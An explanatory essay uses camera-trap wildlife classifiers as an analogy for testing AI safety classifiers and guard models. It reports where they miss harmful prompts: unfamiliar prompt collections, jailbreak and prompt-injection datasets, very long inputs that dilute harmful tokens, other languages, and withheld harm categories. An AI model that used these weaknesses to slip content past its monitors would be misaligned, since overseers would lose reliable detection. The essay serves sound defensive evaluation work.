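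Public collections of prompts can stand in for sites when testing a safety classifier, because each has its own style, topics and formatting, much as each camera has its own background. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered 18 such collections containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included requests for harmful content, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent might read.

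Fomin trained activation probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. An ordinary test, which shuffled prompts from all the collections together, gave an AUC (the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one) of 0.996. Fomin then tested on each collection in turn after training on the others. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Probes on three other language models also did worse on collections left out of training, with AUCs between 0.829 and 0.920.

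Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts, so the probe's accuracy on them is its recall. The table shows the results with each collection left out of training, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Collection | Malicious prompts | Recall | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 79.4% | 20.6% |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 71.4% | 28.6% |
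| yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 42.8% | 57.2% |

Pooling all six datasets gives a false-negative rate of about 25%, mostly because Mosscap and LLMail supply 87% of the prompts. That figure would badly mislead someone whose traffic resembled HarmBench. Sorting the results by type of harm would not reveal the problem, because AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. The results also depend on the language model whose internal states the probe reads. The probe on Llama 3.1 caught 98.9% of InjecAgent prompts, while a similar probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

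Fomin found signs of the shortcut that camera backgrounds make possible. A second classifier, using the same internal states, correctly identified a prompt's collection 89% of the time. Five collections were entirely harmless and six entirely malicious, so for these, knowing the source is enough to classify the prompt. When the probe had not trained on the Enron collection's harmless business emails, it wrongly flagged 17.4% of them, probably because many of the emails left in the training data contained attacks.

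Even for five collections that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower on average when Fomin left the tested collection out of training. Seven standard remedies changed overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the whole gap, because switching off 14 features that looked like shortcuts made almost no difference.

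Testing on a left-out prompt collection differs from the camera-trap tests in two important ways. Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to training or testing at random from a large pool, while public prompt collections are the ones that researchers happened to publish, so an average over them does not estimate the miss rate for a company's next customer. Fomin also warns that leaving out a collection does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the classifier, which requires a separate test.

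### When new prompts are also harder

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. The best model on the public prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

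These accuracies are hard to compare because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 7% of the new ones. By Young's totals, Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Only 10 of the 145 were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29–36%. The same calculation gives a recall of 90–91% on the public prompts. The false-negative rate therefore rose from about 10% to 64–71%, which the change in the share of harmless prompts can't explain.

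For another model, LlamaGuard-3-8B, the class mix explains almost all of the drop in accuracy from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones. The model caught 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones, so its recall barely changed. It let most prompts through, which was correct for the harmless prompts in the public set and raised its accuracy there.

Young suggests that some models may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the gap could have other causes. One is that the harm in Young's new prompts was less explicit. Qwen3Guard's extra misses could come from the new prompts being unfamiliar, harder, or both. Training a copy of the model on some of the new prompts and testing it on the rest would help separate these two causes, as Koh and colleagues propose for images.

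### Running a held-out site test

For a safety classifier, a site is a setting whose records share features unrelated to the harm. For example, one customer's records may all begin with the same standing instructions or concern the same line of business. The tester should first label every record with its source, customer, language and date, then group the records to suit the decision the test will inform. A company about to launch in Indonesian should hold out whole languages. One that expects new customers should hold out whole customers, and one that wants to know how long a classifier will keep working should hold out the most recent months.

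If the groups are too small, data from the same site can end up in both the training and test sets. Fomin merged two collections, Gandalf and Mosscap, because both used the same instructions for protecting a password. Similarly, a tester should combine accounts that belong to the same company. When both customers and dates matter, the strictest test uses data from new customers, collected in later months than any of the training data.

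Near-duplicate prompts need attention before the data is split into training and test sets. People copy attack prompts and change a few words, and a program that writes synthetic examples may produce hundreds of variants of one prompt. Suppose 600 of 1,000 harmful test records are variants of prompts in the training data. If the classifier catches 99% of those and 60% of the rest, its overall false-negative rate is 16.6%, but its rate on unfamiliar prompts is 40%. The tester can remove the copies from the test set or keep all variants of a prompt in the same set. Real traffic also contains repeated attacks, so a separate false-negative rate for them is useful.

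The tester then assigns whole groups to training, tuning or testing. The threshold should not be chosen on the test groups, because choosing it is part of tuning and the best threshold varied widely between Fomin's held-out collections. If the team uses the test results to choose between two classifiers, the test groups become tuning data, and the team needs new groups to produce the final figure.

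One held-out group can be unusually easy or hard, so it is better to test on each group in turn, retraining the model without that group each time. Each round took only minutes for Fomin's probes, but a team with a large fine-tuned model might divide the groups into five batches and train only five times. Someone testing a purchased classifier usually can't retrain it and may not know what was in its training data. The best substitute is records from after its release, from customers whose data the supplier has never had.

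The report should give the number of positives, the number of misses and the false-negative rate for each group, as well as the worst group and the spread across groups. *WILDS* includes a classifier for toxic online comments, which is similar to a safety classifier. Its average accuracy was 92.2%, but when Koh and colleagues measured accuracy separately on the toxic and harmless comments that mentioned each demographic group, the lowest result was 56.0%.

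When groups are small, the worst result can also be bad luck. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 90% in every group, and the test has 20 groups with ten positives each. There is a 77% chance that at least one group will have three or more misses, giving it a measured recall of 70% or less. For a benchmark of product reviews with many small groups, Koh and colleagues reported the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers instead of the minimum. It was 53.8%, compared with an average of 71.9%. A safety team with hundreds of small customers could do the same with recall, then collect more positives from the customers with the lowest results to find out where recall is actually low.

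## Testing on night images and other weak signals

Camera traps take many of their pictures in the dark, and a test on held-out sites may hide a higher miss rate at night if it combines day and night images into a single figure. Testers therefore report results for slices, or subsets of the test cases, such as all the night images. Safety classifiers also receive inputs that carry less usable information than their training data, such as messages in less common languages or conversations too long to process in full.

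### What changes at night

Most camera traps light the scene at night with an infrared flash, because a visible flash can frighten animals away. *The Potential of Diffusion-Based Near-Infrared Image Colorization* explains that this light is mostly invisible to people and produces greyscale pictures. A species classifier therefore can't use coat colour. The flash also lights only nearby objects, so an animal at the back of the scene may barely show. In low light the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves.

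### Classifiers trained on both day and night images

*Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025) compared online volunteers with two AI classifiers on 51,588 images from 35 cameras in Doñana National Park in Spain. One classifier, EfficientNet, processes whole images, and about 70% of its training data came from the same park. The other, DeepFaune, crops the image to each animal before identifying it. Three mammal specialists supplied the correct labels: empty, human or one of five kinds of animal.

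Only the volunteers had significantly lower recall at night. Their odds (recall divided by one minus recall) fell by about 70%, which would turn a daytime recall of 90% into 73%. DeepFaune's odds fell by enough to turn 90% into 84%, but this could be chance, and EfficientNet's did not change significantly. At night, both classifiers had higher recall than the volunteers for four of the five kinds of animal.

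Red foxes were the only animals with significantly lower recall at night when the researchers combined all three methods. The drop was equivalent to going from 90% to 80%. Deer and wild boar showed no significant change. Badgers, rabbits and hares appeared too rarely by day for the researchers to compare day with night.

Maile, Duggan and Mousseau (2023), in *The successes and pitfalls*, tested a model on 114 events from 12 cameras in the exclusion zone around the Chernobyl nuclear plant. Five of the cameras were at sites that had also supplied training images, though from other dates. The model succeeded in 27 of 46 daytime events (59%) and 31 of 68 events in low light (46%). With so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points better in low light to 32 points worse. An event counted as a success only if the model got both the species and the number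 of animals right, so these rates don't measure recall. The model reported 128 red deer where people had counted 93, so some of its failures were probably miscounts.

The difference in accuracy between day and night images can disappear at cameras that supplied the training images. In *ClassifyMe*, Falzon, Lawson and colleagues (2019) tested species classifiers for part of New South Wales on 100 daylight and 100 infrared images of each of nine classes. Accuracy was 98.6% in daylight and 98.7% in infrared, and using equal numbers per class kept the mix of species from distorting the comparison. For Wisconsin, accuracy was 95.9% in daylight and 98.0% in infrared. But the training and test images came from the same cameras, so the result is little evidence of how accurate the classifiers would be on night images from a new site.

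Training one model on day and night images together also seems to work better than training a separate model for each. Tan, Chao and colleagues (2022), in *Animal Detection and Classification from Camera Trap Images*, compared the two approaches on 25,657 images from a tiger and leopard reserve in China. One detector's mean average precision was 97.3% when trained on day images alone, 97.0% on night images alone and 98.0% on both. The night-only version did worse than its average on some species, including dogs, at 88.2%. The joint version scored at least 95.3% on every species, although its test presumably included the easier daytime images.

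### SatoyamaCT and the gap between regions

*SATOYAMACT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of night images. It uses 12,642 cropped images of animals from three regions of Japan's satoyama, a landscape of farms, woods and villages where deer, boar and macaques damage harvests. About 76% of the images are infrared. The Mie images come from photographs, and the Shizuoka and Wakayama images come from video. MegaDetector found and cropped the animals at a confidence threshold of 0.5, so the results exclude any animal it missed.

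The researchers trained classifiers to identify the five most common species in two regions and tested them on the third. They did this with four backbones, which are large networks already trained on other images. They kept two of the backbones fixed and trained only a simple classifier on the output of each. For the other two, they retrained the whole network. The table gives accuracy in each held-out region and the gap between Wakayama and the average of the other two.

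| Backbone | Mie | Shizuoka | Wakayama | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, fixed | 83.9% | 81.6% | 59.3% | 23 |
| DINOv2, fixed | 97.5% | 95.5% | 80.3% | 16 |
| ImageNet ViT, retrained | 88.4% | 95.7% | 72.5% | 20 |
| BioCLIP, retrained | 86.1% | 93.4% | 62.8% | 27 |

The best backbone raised accuracy everywhere but left Wakayama 16 points behind. Training methods designed for unfamiliar settings did not close the gap either. One of them, GroupDRO, gives extra weight to whichever group of training data the model handles worst. It cut the gap in macro F1 from 0.143 to 0.085, but most of the change came from Mie, where the score fell from 0.536 to 0.430. The score in Wakayama rose only from 0.371 to 0.375. A tester who tracks only the gap between slices can therefore think the hard slice has improved when the easy one has got worse.

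The difference between photographs and video does not explain the gap. When the researchers used only the two video regions, accuracy was 83.6% in Shizuoka and 53.1% in Wakayama, although the model tested on Wakayama had less than half as much training data.

Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the Wakayama data itself, but the models' unfamiliarity with the site probably accounts for some of it too. The retrained ImageNet model scored 72.5% in Wakayama without any training images from there. When the researchers trained it on images from some of the Wakayama camera positions and tested it on another, it scored between 78% and 93% at the five main positions. The simple classifier on fixed BioCLIP features showed no such improvement.

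The researchers tested sika deer alone to isolate the effect of light. A model trained on daytime colour images had a recall of 63% on infrared images, and one trained on infrared images had a recall of 75% on daytime ones. The researchers infer that moving from colour to infrared is harder than the reverse. But they do not report recall for deer when the training and test images were taken in the same light, so it is unclear how many misses the change in light caused.

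These studies suggest that night is a smaller problem than a new region, as long as the training data include plenty of night images. Classifiers trained on both day and night images usually lost only a few points at night, if any, whereas every model lost at least 16 in Wakayama. The regional gap also appeared in data that were three-quarters infrared. A model trained only on daytime images, however, had a recall of 63% for deer, which is a reason not to use it at night without a separate test.

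The results for unknown species are similar. The researchers checked whether models trained on the five common species were less certain about animals of other species. They measured this by AUC, here the chance that an unknown animal gets a higher uncertainty score than a known one. The best method had an AUC of 0.955 on all images and 0.946 on infrared images alone. A simpler method, which uses only the model's highest confidence score, had AUCs of 0.825 and 0.818. Its AUC varied more by region, from 0.964 in Mie to 0.844 in Shizuoka and 0.663 in Wakayama. Another method, which compared each animal with typical examples of the known species, did worse on infrared images, with its AUC falling from 0.690 to 0.590.

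A project can also have people label the images the model is least certain about. If the fixed BioCLIP classifier handled only the more confident half of the Wakayama images, its accuracy on that half would be 81.5%, compared with 59.3% on all of them. Out of 1,000 images, the classifier gets about 407 wrong. Reviewers would receive the 500 least certain images, which contain about 314 of those errors, and the other 93 would go unchecked.

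Some of the unchecked errors would have high confidence scores. In Wakayama, the classifier labelled some hares, boar and raccoon dogs as deer with a confidence of 0.97 to 0.99. A standard correction for overconfidence made the confidence scores more accurate in Mie and Shizuoka but less accurate in Wakayama. Sending uncertain cases to reviewers is therefore a good use of their time, but it can't replace checking some of the confident ones.

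### Separating night from species and site

Badgers are active mostly at night and many birds by day. If a classifier is bad at recognizing badgers, its night results will look bad even if darkness doesn't affect its accuracy. The same happens if one difficult camera takes most of the night pictures. The invented results below are for two sites and two species.

| Site and species | Day: misses / images | Night: misses / images | Miss rate, day and night |
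|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, deer | 40 / 800 | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| Site A, badger | 4 / 20 | 36 / 180 | 20% |
| Site B, deer | 24 / 160 | 18 / 120 | 15% |
| Site B, badger | 8 / 20 | 240 / 600 | 40% |
| All | 76 / 1,000 | 299 / 1,000 | 7.6% by day, 29.9% at night |

The total miss rate is almost four times as high at night, but within each row it is the same by day and by night. The whole difference comes from the 600 night images of badgers at Site B. Better flashes would not lower the miss rate, but more training images of badgers might.

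The tester can get one fair figure each for day and night by giving each row the same weight in both. With equal weights, the miss rate in this example is 20% for both. The table has only 20 daytime badger images at each site, so the tester could easily overlook a real difference for badgers. If a cell is nearly empty, as it was for badgers in Doñana, the tester should report that the comparison was not possible.

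Other conditions can coincide with night. At Chernobyl the success rate was 34% in rain or snow and 56% without, a larger difference than between night and day, and precipitation was correlated with time of day. Night was also so closely tied to image contrast that Maile and colleagues left night out of their statistical model, so the model doesn't estimate the effect of night on its own.

Santoro and colleagues found that the AI classifiers' "empty" labels were much less reliable at night, and warned that the classifiers may be missing nocturnal animals. Part of such a drop can come from a larger share of images containing animals, even if the miss rate stays the same. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of animals and correctly labels 95% of empty images, both day and night. If 80% of daytime images are empty, about 1.3% of its "empty" labels will be wrong. If only 40% of night images are empty,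 about 7.3% will be wrong.

The definition of night also affects which images go into the slice. Santoro and colleagues used the times of sunrise and sunset and left out dawn and dusk. Maile and colleagues checked whether the camera had switched on its infrared lamps, and Inoshita and colleagues measured how much colour the picture contained. An infrared picture taken in deep shade on a winter afternoon would be a day image under the first definition and a night image under the other two. A definition based on the image is better than one based on the clock for testing whether poor images cause misses.

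### Long inputs to safety classifiers

Several kinds of input make a harm harder for a safety classifier to detect without changing the harm itself, roughly as night makes an animal harder to detect in a camera-trap image. Researchers have measured this for long inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested detectors for cyber-attack requests on short prompts, on very long ones of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words), and on synthetic conversations with several turns. The table gives the false-negative rate for four activation probes and two language models prompted to act as classifiers.

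| Detector | Short prompts | Long prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Probe that uses short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

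The first two probes look usable on short prompts, with recalls of 86% and 90%, but their recalls fall to about 1% and 12% on long prompts. A test containing only short prompts would not have shown this drop.

The simplest probe fails because it gives each token a score and averages them all:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Suppose the alarm threshold is zero, harmful tokens score +5 and harmless ones score −1. A prompt with 20 of each averages +2 and raises an alarm. If the same 20 harmful tokens appear in a 900,000-token text, the average is almost −1 and there is no alarm. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem important, but the huge number of other tokens can still outweigh them. The fourth probe in the table takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so the rest of the text can't dilute it.

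That approach could raise more false alarms on long harmless texts, which contain many more runs that might score highly by chance. The window probe still flagged only 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Another design, which kept only the highest-scoring individual tokens, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. A tester therefore needs harmless cases as long as the harmful ones.

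The long attacks differed from the short ones in their harmful requests as well as their length. But some detectors missed very few of the long attacks, so the requests were not impossible to recognise. Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem, much as training on night images helps a species classifier, though it made training 22 times as expensive. The window probe still missed 26% of conversations, even though its training data included conversations.

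### Languages, speech and missing context

*UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests guard models on safety policies in African languages. It reports that every family of models scored highest in English, where one Qwen model had an F1 score of 98.6 out of 100. It calls English tests a "deceptive ceiling" for performance in languages with less training data. But a lower F1 score doesn't show whether misses or false alarms increased.

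*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports recall for 13 language settings combined. The researchers drew their test cases from national and regional rules on AI and wrote them directly in each language. On simple requests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% of the harmful cases, Qwen3Guard-8B 44% and Llama Guard 3 8B 34%. When the requests had more context and local detail, the figures fell to 72%, 4% and 3%.

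We can't blame these misses on language alone. The pooled figures don't show whether recall was lower in Turkish than in English. Gpt-oss-safeguard also received the relevant rule with each case, while the other two models relied on their own general categories of harm. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 0.61 on the simple requests but 0.85 on PolyGuardPrompts, an older multilingual test, so the rules and the style of the requests probably mattered a lot.

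PolyGuardPrompts consists of translations from English. Zhao and colleagues object that translation often loses local expressions and meanings, which is a good reason not to rely on it to estimate recall in real use. But the same request appears in every language, so comparing translations changes one condition and keeps the subject the same, like the deer-only test in SatoyamaCT. It is probably best to use translated cases to test whether language causes misses, and cases from native speakers to measure how many misses there are.

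A high score in English does not establish that a classifier works in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guard model, makes this point. Its developers checked the model on PolyGuardPrompts throughout development, as well as on their own multilingual data.

None of these studies tested scanned pages, speech or truncated conversations, so what follows is inference. A scan or recording usually has to be converted to text before a text classifier can process it. Harms can be lost at this stage too if the conversion drops words, so the test should start from the original scan or recording, not from a clean transcript.

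Truncating conversations limits recall, however good the classifier is. Suppose a system passes only the last 8,000 tokens of each conversation to the classifier, and in 10% of harmful conversations all the harmful content comes earlier. The classifier then can't exceed 90% recall except by luck. To find such cases, the tester needs to save the exact text the classifier received and compare it with the full conversation the reviewers labelled.

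These conditions overlap just as night overlaps with species. If nearly all of a company's Indonesian traffic comes from one customer with a homework app, low recall in Indonesian may have more to do with that customer than with the language. The tester can build the same kind of table as for the badgers, with customer and type of harm in the rows and either language or input length (short or long) in the columns. The tester still needs to hold out whole customers, because the Japanese results suggest that training on a difficult condition doesn't remove the problem of a new site.

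## Testing on rare and unknown classes

A classifier may miss an animal because its species is rare, even at a familiar site in good light. A species can be rare in three ways, and each needs a different test. It may have few images in the training data, it may appear in only a tiny share of the images the classifier processes once deployed, or it may be missing from the classifier's list of species.

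A class can be rare in use but common in a dataset. Harm is rare in live traffic, but almost half of the prompts in Fomin's collections were malicious. Low prevalence in use lowers precision but not recall, as in the million-record example. Burkard, Francazi and colleagues, in *Automated single species identification in camera trap images*, trained a model to find grey herons beside Swiss streams. At the camera with the most herons, 7.3% of the test images contained one and the model's precision was 55%. At the other cameras, only 1.2% of images contained a heron and precision was 29%, even though the false-positive rate was lower (2.3% against 5.8%).

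### How a prior hides a rare species

A classifier learns from its training data how common each species is. Statisticians call this expectation the prior, and Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence in the image:

odds given the image = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the image would be if the animal belonged to the rare species than if it belonged to the common one. Suppose an image has a likelihood ratio of 50. If one training image in 1,000 showed the rare species, the prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%, so the classifier chooses the common species. If one training image in 20 showed the rare species, the prior odds are 1 to 19. The same image then has odds of 50 to 19, a probability of about 72%, and the classifier chooses the rare species.

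With prior odds of 1 to 999, the classifier labels an image as the rare species only when the evidence in the image favours that species by more than 999 to 1. If the species really is that scarce at the site, this rule produces the fewest errors overall, but it is a bad rule for a biologist who set up the cameras to find that species and would gladly check some extra photos of deer.

Large class imbalances are normal in camera-trap data. At the cameras Jeon and colleagues studied, the two most common classes had about 4,500 images on average and the two rarest had about 49.

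When the mix of species in use differs from the mix in training, a standard correction replaces the old prior with the new one:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

In the example, raising the species' share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 multiplies the odds by about 53, which raises the probability from 5% to 72%. With several species, the tester multiplies each probability by the species' new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

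For safety classifiers, the correction often goes the other way, lowering the estimated probability of harm. Suppose half of the training records were harmful and the classifier gives a new record a 90% probability of harm. In traffic where 0.01% of records are harmful, the corrected probability is about 0.09%. The correction doesn't change which records score highest, so for a classifier that only separates harmful from harmless, moving the threshold can achieve the same result.

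The correction works only if each class looks the same in use as it did in training, an assumption stated in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). If all the training images of lynx were taken in summer and the camera runs in winter, the likelihood ratios may be wrong, and a new prior won't fix them. The same is true if people start phrasing harmful requests in new ways.

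The classifier's probabilities also have to be accurate, and many classifiers are overconfident. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log odds but can increase the error in the probability. If the classifier's odds in the example were three times too high, its probability would be 13% instead of 5% before the correction and 89% instead of 72% after it.

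A single correction can also be wrong for parts of the data. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) deals with cases where the share of each class depends on another feature, and that relationship changes. If fraud becomes more common among one customer's users and less common among another's, each customer needs a separate correction. For a class with no training examples, the old prior is zero, so the formula can't be used.

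### Learning from few examples

Changing the prior can't make up for evidence the classifier never learned to use. Schneider and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 training images per class for high recall, but Burkard and colleagues point out that that many may be hard to get for rare species.

Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, degraded their training data to find out which results would get worse. They had 82,300 labelled images from the Maasai Mara in Kenya and 40,308 from in and around Bardia National Park in Nepal. In one experiment, they mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training images, usually as a species that people often confuse with the right one. In another, they cut the training set in steps to 1% of its original size. They then checked whether the classifiers' labels led to the same ecological conclusions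 as the experts' labels.

The number of species found at each camera stayed close to the experts' count with up to 10% wrong labels or with half the training images. Conclusions about individual species were less reliable, especially for rarer species and those that look alike. The experts' labels showed that elephants were more likely to live far from human settlements. The classifiers' labels showed this too, even with 10% wrong labels or a tenth of the training images, but a similar pattern for eland, an antelope with 407 training images, disappeared. For nilgai, an antelope in Nepal with 185 training images, no version of the classifier led to the right conclusion.

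The number of training images only partly explains how reliably the classifiers identified a species. Grant's gazelle had 543 training images, almost as many as the elephant's 549, but its results were unreliable. Bevan and colleagues think the classifiers confused it with Thomson's gazelle, which had 5,580. Bayes' rule may explain the confusion. An image of a gazelle may fit both species about equally well, so the result depends mostly on the prior, which favours Thomson's gazelle. The prior hardly matters for an elephant, because the image fits one species much better than the others.

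Bevan and colleagues discarded every label that the classifiers assigned with less than 70% confidence. Wrong training labels lowered the classifiers' confidence, so some rarer species disappeared from the results. The researchers acknowledge that their accuracy measures leave out these species, which makes the classifiers look better than they were. A recall test should instead give a score of 0% to any species the classifier never finds.

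Jeon and colleagues tried to compensate for imbalance with a training method called balanced softmax. It includes the number of training images of each species in the calculation during training, so that the model's own scores don't have to reflect how common a species is. The method didn't help on its own. Average accuracy per species at 20 cameras was 85.1%, compared with 85.9% for ordinary training. When balanced softmax was combined with a method that updates only a small part of the model, accuracy reached 90.3%.

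These tests left out species with fewer than ten images in a period. When Jeon and colleagues added these species to the test at ten cameras, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 66.8% for the model trained with this combined method on images from all periods. It fell only from 82.5% to 73.1% for the original model, which had no local training. The researchers suspect that training on the common animals weakened the model's ability to recognise the rare ones. A team that tested only on common species would have chosen the locally trained model, even though it did worse when rare species were included.

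Large general models also seem to do worse on species with few photographs. In *Is conservation AI ready?*, Paez Salamanca (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to name the species in 10,000 photographs of vertebrates found in Colombia. The photographs came from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify wildlife pictures, so the results don't directly measure accuracy on camera-trap images. The model also had to name a species even when it was unsure.

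Accuracy generally rose with the number of photographs of the species on iNaturalist. For species near the bottom tenth by this count, the study's fitted curves predict accuracy of 6% for amphibians, 10% for fishes, 11% for reptiles, 12% for birds and 41% for mammals.

These predictions are hard to reconcile with the raw results. GPT-5.2 named 9.5% of all the animals correctly and 17.2% of the mammals. If accuracy rises with the number of photographs, the least photographed mammals should score below 17.2%, not 41%. The curves give more weight to answers the model was confident about, but that could raise the average for mammals to at most about 23%, which is too low to explain the gap.

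The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Among mammals, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of photographs was associated with about three times the odds of a correct answer. Claude and Gemini models showed broadly similar patterns, though for amphibians the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.2's stated confidence was little use as a warning, since it rated its confidence as medium or high for 85% of its answers.

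### Overall accuracy and per-class recall

The invented results below are for two classifiers tested on the same 1,000 images.

| Species | Images | Correct, classifier A | Correct, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 900 | 891 (99%) | 846 (94%) |
| Boar | 90 | 81 (90%) | 81 (90%) |
| Lynx | 10 | 1 (10%) | 8 (80%) |
| Overall accuracy | 1,000 | 97.3% | 93.5% |
| Macro recall | | 66.3% | 88.0% |

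The percentages beside each species are per-class recalls, and macro recall is their plain average. Classifier A has the higher overall accuracy but misses nine of the ten lynx, so its macro recall is lower than B's.

Macro recall does not directly account for false alarms. If B labelled 40 of the deer as lynx, only 8 of its 48 lynx labels would be right, a precision of 17%. Because the test has so few lynx, classifying one more or one fewer of them correctly also changes macro recall by 3.3 points. When there are many classes, the average can hide a complete failure in one of them. A classifier with a recall of 95% in 19 harm categories and 0% in the twentieth still has a macro recall of about 90%.

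The choice of measure can change which model a team picks. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (Vyskočil and Picek, 2024) compared models on the Caltech images. At new sites, the BEiT model was more accurate than the Swin model (54.4% against 52.0%) but had a lower macro F1 (21.1 against 24.3). The safest report gives the recall, precision and number of test cases for every class, with any averages underneath.

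### Animals that are not on the list

Most species classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of a class = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

The probabilities of the listed names add up to 100%, so the classifier has to give an unlisted animal one of those names. Suppose the list contains only deer, boar and hare, and a badger gets scores of 1, −3 and −3. Softmax gives "deer" a probability of about 96%. A clear picture of a deer with scores of 6, 2 and 2 gets the same 96%, because only the differences between the scores matter. A high probability may therefore just mean that the other names fit even worse.

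Giving a model a longer list of classes to choose from creates other errors. Jeon and colleagues tested a model not trained for the site at ten cameras. Its accuracy fell from 82.5% when it chose only among the species expected there to 37.8% when it chose among 1,096 classes.

Another solution is to let the classifier answer "unknown". To test this, the tester adds images of species that were not in the training data and measures how many the classifier labels "unknown". The tester also has to measure how many animals of known species it still names correctly, because a classifier that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score on the first measure. Some of the new species should resemble the known ones, because a classifier trained on European animals might reject a giraffe but still mistake an unfamiliar deer for a species it knows.

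Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, using ten known classes of African animals and unlisted species that included zebras, giraffes and impalas. The simplest method labels an animal "unknown" whenever the highest probability is below a threshold. It rejected 93.5% of the unlisted animals, but the share of rhinos named correctly fell from 88.8% to 64.7%, and the share of buffalo from 86.4% to 58.3%.

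The researchers' own method also compares each image with the average image features of every known class, and treats disagreement between this comparison and the classifier as a sign of an unknown animal. It rejected 95.5% of the unlisted animals and still named 77.6% of the rhinos correctly. The two methods had almost the same AUC (0.931 and 0.934), so comparing AUCs would not have revealed the difference for rhinos. SatoyamaCT also used AUC for unknown species.

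A more extreme failure occurred in a test with Swedish animals. A method called GROOD rejected 99.2% of the unlisted species but correctly named no horses, pigs or wolves. Without an "unknown" option, the same classifier had correctly named more than 90% of each.

An "unknown" option is harder to use in a safety classifier. People constantly send AI models new kinds of harmless requests, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag many of them. If it flagged 5% of the harmless records in the million-record example, reviewers would have about 50,000 extra cases to check.

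However, a safety classifier doesn't always need to recognise that a harm is new. If it flags an unfamiliar kind of fraud as a cyber-attack, the category is wrong but the alarm is still useful. The dangerous error is to label the fraud "harmless", which is also one of the classifier's classes and usually by far the most common in use.

### Recall by harm category

A classifier's false-negative rate for one kind of harm is a poor guide to its rate for others. The 17.1% rate for GPT-6 Astra, for example, comes from a test of biology requests only. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guard models in several domains and reports recall separately for each category of risk. In its test for the International Baccalaureate, an international school programme, a system listed as LLM Guard had recalls of 59%, 49% and 75% in the three categories, with false-positive rates between 1.8% and 3.5%. Microsoft's Azure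 Content Safety had recalls of 7%, 1% and 0%. A general moderation service may have no category for some of a school programme's rules, and would then miss violations much as a species classifier misses an animal that isn't on its list.

Some harm categories have little data for training or testing. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a public collection of safety data, contains 15,012 examples with a majority label of "unsafe". Some of its harm categories are the main category for fewer than 150 of these examples.

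### Withholding a category from training

A tester can estimate how a safety classifier would handle a new kind of harm by removing one known category from the training data, retraining the classifier and measuring its recall on that category. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) does this with four randomly chosen categories at once. Its guard model labels each prompt only as safe or unsafe, so it could flag the withheld harms without needing a separate label for each category.

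They report F1. The data set assigns these categories to unsafe prompts. If the test for each category contained only unsafe prompts, false alarms were impossible and F1 can be converted to recall:

recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

The table gives the recalls calculated this way.

| Category | F1 with the category in training | F1 with it withheld | Recall with it in training | Recall with it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
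| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |
| False information and disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100 | 97% | 100% |

For copyright, the false-negative rate rose from about 23% to 55%. The rates for the other three categories hardly changed, which Islam and Surdeanu take as evidence that the model learned general signs of unsafe requests instead of memorising the vocabulary of each topic. Another explanation is that the remaining training data contained similar material. Threats of violence probably resemble toxic language, which stayed in the training data, while a request for the full text of a novel can look like an ordinary question about books.

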